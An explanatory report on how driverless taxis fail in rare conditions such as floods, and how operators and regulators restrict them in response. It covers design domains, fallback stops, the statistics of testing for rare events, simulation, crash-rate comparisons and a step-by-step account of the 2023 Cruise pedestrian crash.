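# Automated driving in rare and chaotic conditions: how it fails, and how operators restrict it in response

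## What a driverless car is permitted to do, and what happens at the limits

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of a car's driving within set conditions, so that no human has to watch the road. Several companies, called operators in this report, use such systems to run fleets of taxis with nobody at the wheel. The operator often develops the driving system too. The cars handle ordinary traffic well but have done worse in rare or chaotic conditions, such as flooded streets, a city-wide power cut or a motorway with closed lanes. After such a failure, the operator or a public authority usually imposes a restriction, meaning a new or tighter limit on where, when, how fast or in what numbers the cars may drive.

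One such failure took place in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026, when an empty taxi operated by Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood then swept the car away without injuring anyone, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo first kept its cars away from faster roads when they were likely to flood, while it developed a lasting repair.

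### Automated driving and driver assistance

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the person must supervise throughout and step in when something goes wrong. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the human is still the driver and responsible for the driving.

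At Level 3 and above, the system does all of the driving and counts as an automated driving system. A Level 3 system still depends on a person who can take over within several seconds of an alert. Driverless taxis are Level 4, which means the system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. It can therefore run with no driver, but only within set conditions. A Level 5 system would not be limited to those conditions.

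The automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment, and brand names do not reliably indicate it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, points out that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature requires constant human supervision. Tesla has also run a taxi service in Austin since June 2025 that it describes as fully autonomous. If a driver-assistance feature fails in fog, investigators have to ask what the driver was doing, a question that does not apply to a driverless taxi.

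### Design, current approval and permit

Every Level 4 system has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its engineers designed it to work. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A city taxi needs a longer specification. The one below is invented, but it has the form that developers use:

| Attribute | Conditions in which the car may drive itself |
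|---|---|
| Area | Mapped streets inside the city boundary |
| Roads | City streets and main roads; no motorways |
| Speed | Roads with limits up to 45 mph |
| Rain | Light or moderate |
| Light | Day and night |
| Lane markings | Clear and permanent; no temporary markings |

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents a specification of this type written as code, following an international standard, so that test software can check situations against it. The worked example covers ordinary traffic lanes in Sweden with clear markings and excludes bus lanes, tram lanes and temporary markings. The paper also distinguishes restrictive specifications, which allow only what they list, from permissive ones, which allow everything they don't exclude.

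Under a permissive specification, a hazard nobody thought of falls inside the domain by default. A restrictive specification is more cautious, but it classifies situations only by the attributes someone wrote down. The sample above doesn't list water on the road, so it would allow a flooded street with good lane markings and light rain.

Conditions can also change during a trip, as when rain sets in or lane lines fade. Under SAE International's standard, a passing change does not necessarily take the car outside its domain. The driving system itself determines when a change is serious enough to require a response, so in practice the decision depends on the same software whose limits are in question.

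Within the design domain, the operator sets narrower limits on the roads, times of day and weather in which its cars may currently drive. Waymo calls these limits the approved scope of operation. The operator can change them within hours. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo narrowed the scope for all 3,791 affected vehicles by using weather-related controls and changing the cars' maps.

A permit adds a legal boundary, which takes longer to change. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a company to identify its operational design domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. For ordinary cars, the company must first complete at least 50,000 test miles throughout that domain. To amend an existing permit's operating parameters, it needs another 25,000 miles and an updated safety case (a structured argument,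 with evidence, that the system is safe).

A car can stay inside all these boundaries and still fail. For example, a 40 mph road that sometimes floods may be an acceptable place for it to drive until a flood begins.

### What the car does at a limit

Engineers use the term "fallback" for the car's response to a limit or a fault. It begins when the car detects either an internal failure, such as a dead sensor or computer module, or a departure from its operational design domain.

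Often the car is working properly but the situation is unclear. The car can then request help from remote assistants, who answer questions or suggest a path but do not normally steer. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

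In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo described how its cars get advice from human assistants. The assistants answer requests within seconds on average, and the driving system stays in control while it waits. The system resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers, and it can reject the advice it receives. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

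A car's power to reject a remote assistant's advice does not always prevent a mistake. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff cite an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, into a Waymo car that passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after a remote assistant had supplied incorrect information. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Markey's office is a political source and wants tighter rules, but the refusals leave a gap in the evidence, because the number of requests for help would give outsiders some idea of how often cars meet situations they cannot handle alone.

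If advice does not resolve the problem, or if a fault needs an immediate response, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre. It may switch to a backup computer or power supply, slow down and limit how sharply it turns. It may also drive briefly outside its operational design domain to finish the manoeuvre. The manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car can stop in its current lane, stop on the shoulder or return to the depot.

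Someone may then have to move the car. Tesla allows its remote staff to take direct control as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

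Hans and Walter (2025) argue in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that relying on advice alone has a weakness. They say remote assistance works only from a standstill, so the car must first stop, which can disrupt traffic. Waymo's letter instead describes a car that keeps making driving decisions while it waits for an answer. Both accounts can be true if the car gets answers to easy questions while moving but has to stop for hard ones. Hans has a commercial interest in the comparison because he works for Vay, which provides remote driving, but the objection still applies to any car that cannot proceed until a person replies.

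### Why a stop can be dangerous

A car stopped on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on is in little danger, but in a motorway lane it is an obstacle, and on a narrow street it may block an ambulance. In a flood, stopping is safe only if the car stops short of the water.

SAE International's definition allows all of these stops, since what counts as a minimal risk condition varies with the fault, the design domain and the circumstances. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objected that this makes the test too easy to pass. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a particular system can manage, any system that reliably stops will achieve it, and the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. The Center proposed separating the stop a system can attain from the stop people should expect, given the road and the state of the rest of the vehicle.

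If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable, a car may be physically unable to reach a shoulder, however good its software. A stop in the lane is then all that anyone can expect. A car that hits a deer and loses its sensors may also stop in its lane, because it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. In that case the driving system has failed, even if it did the best it could, because the car was still physically able to reach the shoulder. The Center conceded that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator could belong to either. Even so, the distinction is useful for judging real stoppages. Under the standard's wording, an operator could correctly report that a car had reached a minimal risk condition while the car was blocking a junction.

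How a car stops also matters. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that reaches roadworks outside its design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it through before it continues alone. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator can no longer help, and the driving system is in a place it wasn't designed for. Unless engineers have planned for this, the car might hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

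Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time and concluded that, on their assumptions, braking this way can be unsafe. Hans of Vay is also a co-author of the 2026 preprint, though here the argument counts against careless remote driving as much as against its competitors. Some operators told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over when they cannot reach remote staff in time. This works only if the road has somewhere to pull over and the car can still find it.

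### Restrictions, recalls and permits

Because the fallback can itself cause harm, operators and regulators also try to keep cars out of situations that would trigger it. The main kinds of restriction are these:

- A pause suspends service altogether in an area or on a class of road, as Waymo did for a time in San Antonio.
- Excluded roads are streets, lanes or zones that the operator removes from the area where its cars may drive.
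- Weather limits keep cars off some or all roads when rain, fog or another condition passes a set threshold.
- Speed caps lower the speed at which the cars may travel, or bar them from roads with higher limits.
- A smaller fleet reduces the number of cars on the road at once, and so the number that can get stuck together.

Operators often adopt these measures themselves. The California DMV can also limit the size of a fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

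A recall is a formal safety filing under US federal law in which a manufacturer names a defect and its remedy. A state permit authorises testing driverless cars or offering rides in them on the state's public roads. The state can attach conditions to the permit or suspend it.

When a driverless fleet is recalled, the cars don't go back to a dealer. Waymo owns every vehicle in the flood recall and restricted them all on 20 April, four days before its safety board decided to conduct a recall. Electrek (2026) described the remedy as an over-the-air software update, but Waymo reported in its filing only that it had excluded additional risky conditions from the approved scope and was still developing the final remedy. A temporary measure like this, which stands until the manufacturer repairs the defect, is called an interim remedy.

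### Why most of the evidence is American

Most public evidence about these failures comes from the United States, and most of it concerns Waymo, partly because of disclosure rules. NHTSA publishes recall filings, so anyone can read Waymo's description of the flood defect, or of the later one that let its cars enter motorway construction zones at speed, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). California's new rules require companies to report system failures and immobilised vehicles. Where companies have no such duty, outsiders depend on news reports and passers-by with cameras, so a lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety.

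Fleet size is the other reason. In February 2026, Waymo's cars were each week covering more than four million miles and providing over 400,000 rides. At that rate, a situation that occurs once in ten million miles comes up about every two and a half weeks. A fleet of 100 cars driving the same distance per car would go almost a year and a half between encounters. A count of incidents therefore makes the largest operator look worst, even if its cars are no more likely to fail on any given mile.

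Performance also matters, but the available figures cover only injuries. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, and it leaves out incidents such as an empty taxi floating away in a flood or blocking a junction for an hour.

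## Why testing misses rare conditions

Over millions of test miles, an operator's cars will meet common hazards many times, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, but they may never meet rarer conditions. Suppose, as an invented example, that cars meet a certain kind of flooded road once every 20 million miles on average. Test programmes of 10 million miles would then average half an encounter each.

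If encounters occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. When m = 0.5, that chance is about 61%, so the programme will probably end without any car encountering the flood. A programme that drove only California's minimum of 50,000 test miles would have a 99.75% chance of missing it.

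A commercial fleet drives much further. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars. Over 170 million miles, the expected number of encounters is 8.5, and the chance of none is about 1 in 5,000. The first encounter is therefore likely to happen in commercial service, possibly with a passenger on board.

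Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together come up regularly for a large fleet. If there were 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in 20 million miles, 10 million test miles would miss about 607 of them. A fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would encounter one of these situations about 200 times a week.

### What a clean record can show

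In practice nobody knows the true rate in advance, so engineers have to work backwards from the test record. Let p be the chance of an event in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without the event is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

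After 10 million miles without a flood, an operator can be 95% confident only that its vehicles encounter floods less than once every 3.3 million miles, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If its fleet drives four million miles a week, it could still encounter more than one flood a week.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, is the best-known application to driverless cars. It calculates how far cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

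This is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet with the same death rate would have to drive to measure that rate to within 20%. It would need to record about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)², which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are far more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate. Test driving can therefore produce useful evidence about ordinary injuries long before it can about deaths.

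*Automated Driving System Safety*, a 2020 paper published by SAE International, objected that RAND's model and similar ones relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact calculation above, and it matters little for an estimate based on 96 deaths. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) pointed to two aerospace papers that had made RAND's basic argument almost 25 years before RAND did.

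When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the RAND threshold. The company still considers this too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The total also combines miles from many versions of Waymo's software and hardware, whereas the rule of three applies to a single, unchanging failure rate.

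A few safe encounters with a hazard are also weak evidence that a system can handle it reliably. If a fleet met the hypothetical flood eight times and stopped safely each time, the true chance of failure per encounter could still be as high as 31%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of eight safe stops in a row (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three works for an event that engineers have already named. For kinds of situation that have not yet appeared, they can use the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

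Suppose that a small test fleet logs 20 unusual situations:

| Kind of situation | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Double-parked lorry | 8 |
| Roadworks | 6 |
| Emergency vehicle | 3 |
| Fallen branch | 1 |
| Loose horse | 1 |
| Flooded lane | 1 |

Three kinds appear only once, so the estimate is 3/20, or 15%. This works because a record removed at random from the 20 can stand in for the next, unknown one. Its kind will be missing from the other 19 only if it was the sole record of that kind, which is true of three of the 20.

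The estimate covers the share of future encounters that will be of a new kind. It does not measure how many unseen kinds there are or how dangerous they might be, and it depends on how narrowly engineers define each kind. If the six roadworks had six different layouts and the engineers counted each as its own kind, nine kinds would appear only once and the estimate would rise to 45%. An operator that uses broad categories will look better tested than one that uses narrow ones, even if their cars have driven through the same situations.

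### When many cars meet the same hazard

All of these calculations assume that encounters are independent. Storms and power cuts violate that assumption because they affect many cars at once, as in San Francisco in December 2025. If flood encounters still average one in 20 million miles but come in storms that each catch 50 cars, there is only one storm per billion miles. The chance that 10 million test miles include no flood encounter then rises from 61% to 99%, and even 170 million miles have an 84% chance of including none. The expected number of encounters in those 170 million miles is still 8.5, but that average now reflects a large chance of none and a small chance of 50 or more in a single evening.

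Mileage is also a poor measure of exposure to weather, because adding cars increases the miles driven but doesn't make storms more frequent. If a severe flood hits a city once every five years on average, a one-year test has an 82% chance of missing it, whether the operator runs ten cars or 1,000.

Fifty cars caught in a flood run the same software in the same rain, so if one misjudges the water, others probably will too. They therefore don't count as 50 independent tests. The operator also has very little time to learn from the first failure before the next car arrives.

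### New places and new combinations

Soon after the RAND report appeared, a participant in another discussion among safety engineers read it as showing that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates with human drivers' rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this would hold only "under the same range and frequency of conditions". A million miles on dry roads therefore cannot show how often automated vehicles would crash on wet or flooded ones.

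The mix of test conditions can change a result even when the system stays the same. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. Both could have reweighted their results to match the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, which gives 90.7%.

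Wiesbrock concludes that tests must represent conditions in proportion to how often they occur and cover all the important ones. These aims conflict for rare hazards such as floods, because a proportional test set will contain almost none of them. A developer can deliberately test many floods and then weight the results by how often floods occur, but for a new city it may have only a rough idea of that frequency.

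Crash rates vary with place and road type. In Waymo's comparison, which adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most, the benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few motorway miles for a separate estimate, and its main cities have had no appreciable snow. Its record there is therefore weak evidence of how its cars would perform on an icy motorway.

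Two familiar conditions can also combine into an unfamiliar one. Thirty conditions, such as heavy rain, a missing lane line or a police officer directing traffic, can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Many of these combinations will never occur, but some occur more often than chance would suggest, because a storm can bring heavy rain, fallen branches and dark traffic lights on the same night. A car may cope well with one dark light by asking a remote assistant, but if lights fail across a whole city, hundreds of cars may ask at the same time.

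Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that connections of this kind are almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on complex processes such as weather. They propose deriving the operational design domain from recorded conditions instead. Their method treats each recorded set of conditions as a point and scores any new set from 0 to 1 by how close it lies to the recorded points. A new set that scores below a chosen threshold is outside the domain.

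This method could flag an unfamiliar combination even if each of its parts was familiar. But Christensen and colleagues validated it on synthetic data and an aviation example, so its value for city driving is still unproven. It also depends on what the sensors record. If no measurement reflects water depth, a flooded street and a wet one could receive the same score.

### Known and unknown hazards

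Developers do not expect to test everything. Skoglund and colleagues describe how a developer cuts off the long tail of rare situations at the point where those left out are so unlikely that they no longer pose an unreasonable risk. To choose that point, the developer must estimate how likely and how dangerous the omitted situations are, but these are the situations with the least test data.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, provides a framework for this problem. It deals with hazards that arise although no part has broken, for instance because the software cannot interpret what the sensors detect. The standard divides scenarios according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. The examples here are illustrative:

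| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops correctly at a single dark traffic light | The car cannot judge the depth of water at a crossing that often floods |
| **Unknown** | The car meets a type of parade float that nobody tested and passes it safely | The car drives on through a combination of rain and road layout that nobody tested |

A developer can deal with a known hazard by improving the system or keeping cars away from the hazard. If a hazard is unknown, the developer first has to discover it through test driving, simulation or reports from cars in service. ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but it does not require the developer to find every hazard. For hazards nobody has identified, much of that evidence has to be statistical.

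Whether a scenario counts as known depends on how specifically engineers describe it. A developer can list floods among its known scenarios without knowing a particular way its cars will fail in one. Waymo published a simulation of a flooded street in February 2026, two months before the San Antonio flood, so it had already considered flooding in general. The later recall concerned a narrower failure, limited to faster roads.

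### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation lets engineers test a rare event without waiting for it to happen. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system that generates camera images and matching data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo adapted the system from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large, varied set of videos. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, a fire, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

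Engineers can use a written prompt to change the simulated weather or create a whole scene. They can also rearrange the road, traffic signals and other road users, or replay a real drive with the car acting differently. The system can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected.

According to Waymo, most simulators in the industry are trained only on data from a company's own cars, so they have the same gaps as that data. A model trained on other people's videos can draw on events the company's cars have never encountered. Engineers can also repeat a simulated event as often as they like. Eight real encounters with a flood leave much uncertainty about how a car behaves, but a simulator could produce thousands of variations in the water, light and surrounding traffic.

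Someone still has to request a flood scenario and think of the kind that matters. A submerged cul-de-sac with floating furniture is obviously unsafe to drive into, but the San Antonio car met a less obvious hazard, moving water on a 40 mph road.

The simulated world must also be accurate about whatever affects driving. For a flood, this includes how laser pulses reflect from moving water, how visible the water's depth is and when tyres lose their grip. In a blackout, how human drivers behave at dark junctions matters as much as the physics. A model that generates convincing video can still get any of this wrong. Engineers can check it against recordings of real events, but these are scarce because the events are rare, which is also why the tests missed them. Waymo's announcement contains no validation figures and no results for its driving software in the simulated flood.

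Some researchers try to make testing depend less on the situations people can imagine. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator that fills a road network with realistic traffic and lets dangerous situations arise from the way vehicles interact. The paper reports a test of the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. It estimates 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate it gives for an average human driver.

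The result shows that such a simulator can find failures nobody scripted and estimate how often they occur. That estimate is only as reliable as the simulated traffic. The test also gave the planning module perfect information about the objects around it, so it could not reveal failures caused by misreading a sensor. A traffic simulator that does not model water also cannot produce a flood, however long it runs.

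### The operators' crash record

Operators can reply that results on real roads already show a large safety benefit. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in the 271.3 million miles to June 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes involving any injury, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers.

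Waymo's crash data in this comparison come from federally required reports. The human figures come from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and exclude motorways. Because many minor crashes are never reported, the company adjusts the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It does not adjust the human serious-injury rate, which if anything makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

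The latest peer-reviewed version, by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. It divided crashes into 11 groups and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that these collisions fell by 96%, and suspected serious injuries by 85%.

Evidence also comes from outside the company. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, released *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that has not yet completed peer review. The three researchers started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded incidents that did not fit the comparison, then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged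 whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes involving injury or death was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure, but about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt.

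The estimates agree less closely within individual cities. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Part of the gap probably arises because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for the busy districts where its cars drive most, while the Institute used unadjusted records for the wider urban area. Waymo's cars have a lower crash rate than human drivers under either method, but how much lower in a given city depends heavily on the method. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but its cars drove too few miles there for the difference to mean much.

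The Institute's study found no fatal Waymo crashes. At the local fatal-crash rate, human drivers would have averaged about 1.1 over the same distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none, by the Poisson formula. The absence of fatal Waymo crashes in this period is therefore consistent with either a large safety benefit or none. The evidence from injuries is much stronger.

### How a good average can coexist with an untested tail

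Waymo argues that its cars must handle many of the challenging situations human drivers meet, because otherwise their crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers. This argument is persuasive for hazards its fleet meets regularly, such as the company's examples of pedestrians emerging from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. It does not extend to hazards so rare that they barely affect the average crash rate.

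In the worst case for the invented flood, a Waymo car drives in every time and someone is hurt every time. One such crash in 20 million miles would add 0.05 to the rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The new rate of 0.72 would be 81% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. The effect on serious injuries would be larger. If every flood crash caused one, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 71%. A fleet could therefore fail at every flood it met and still have a much better overall safety record than human drivers.

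Crash rates also leave out failures that don't involve a collision. Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not the delay a stopped car may cause an emergency crew.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman warned against comparing automated driving in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk conditions. He also argued that risk concentrated in particular situations affects public acceptance even when overall safety is good.

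Waymo matches its benchmark to the places where its cars drive but acknowledges that it cannot adjust for every condition, including time of day. Teoh and colleagues found that only two of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads, a share similar to that of human drivers. Without mileage figures for wet roads, nobody can calculate how often Waymo's cars crash on them.

Restrictions make it even harder to compare automated cars with human drivers. If an operator suspends service before a storm, its cars avoid some of the most dangerous miles of the year, while crashes by people who drive through the storm still count in the human benchmark. The suspension may well prevent injuries, but the fleet then accumulates miles without any storm driving, so the operator learns nothing more about how its cars would handle a storm that the forecast missed.

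## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. General Motors owned about 79% of Cruise, which had launched a driverless ride service in the city in September 2021 and started charging for rides in June 2022. By its own count, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian.

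In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash itself. Both relied heavily on Cruise's records and staff, and Exponent's published analysis contains many redactions.

### The fleet reduction of August 2023

Cruise was already under a restriction when the October crash happened. On 17 August, one of its cars had collided with a fire engine at a junction, injuring the car's passenger. Cruise reported in *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023) that the car had identified the fire engine almost immediately. But buildings hid the side street, and the fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. According to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, Cruise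 said this move made the fire engine's path harder to predict, and the car braked but could not avoid the collision.

The California DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) called this an order, but the DMV said Cruise had agreed to it, in a statement quoted in TTNews' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*. Cruise could run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night until the DMV finished its investigation and the company took corrective action. InsideEVs reported that Cruise also updated its software so that cars would slow down when they detected a siren.

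The fleet reduction could make a crash like the one in October less likely, because fewer cars would encounter fewer hazards, but it would not change how each car responds to a hazard or what it does after a crash.

### The collision, second by second

At about 9.29 pm, the empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light at 5th and Market Streets. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards the pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman then stepped onto that crossing against the signal. The table gives times in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her. The figures are Exponent's, except the first two speeds, which Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, read from Exponent's graph.

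| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
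| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and its left front wheel runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The Cruise car stops | 0 mph |
| +1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 mph |

The car had tracked the pedestrian for half a minute before the impact and correctly predicted that she would clear its lane. Its planning software compared the predicted paths of other road users with the car's own path. From 4.8 seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users.

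After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. It braked in response to an unidentified object in the road.

### Could the car have stopped in time?

San Francisco police judged the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Exponent concluded only that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

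That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation. A request to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point. Software that treated the Nissan's collision as an emergency would have had about two seconds to respond. Software that responded only when she landed in the lane would have had to request braking immediately. The car requested it about half a second after she landed. Exponent noted that braking earlier in that half-second might have reduced the severity of the impact, but did not calculate by how much.

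Exponent also compared the car with a human driver, who typically needs two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver travelling at the same speed would have had to brake within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's collision to stop in time. Most would have braked too late, so it is reasonable to call the crash "unavoidable" for a typical driver.

Koopman objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts that a computer may accelerate towards a pedestrian because it confidently predicts that she will have moved before the car arrives. But when the same computer fails to anticipate a collision a few feet away, Exponent compares it with a human driver. That is a low standard, since the industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people.

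Koopman also criticises the car's speed, which rose from 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian spent in its lane. He considers this inconsistent with California's vehicle code. The code requires drivers approaching someone on a crossing to slow down or take any other action needed to protect them, so whether the car broke the law is arguable. The effect on braking is clearer, because braking distance rises with the square of speed. A car travelling at 13.5 mph needs about 54% of the distance to stop that it needs at 18.4 mph.

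### Why the car moved again

Cruise's cars had a subsystem that detected collisions and selected the car's response. After a collision it classified as severe, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a less severe one, the car would pull over out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition. The response depended on what the car had hit, the estimated severity of the impact and which side of the car was involved.

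The subsystem treated anything other than a vehicle or similarly large object as a person, so Exponent concluded that the car's trouble classifying the pedestrian did not affect its decision to pull over. The critical error was in locating her. To work out which side had been hit, the subsystem used tracking data from just before the impact, when she was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. It therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side collision and selected what Cruise called an outermost lane stop.

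The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have been able to stay there. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software calculated that the car still had to move. Exponent called the misclassification of the crash as a side collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. On this account, a correct map might have been enough to keep the car still.

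The car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The resistance of her body made the wheels turn at different rates. The car registered this as a malfunction, so it stopped three seconds later. According to figures Koopman takes from the Quinn Emanuel report, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

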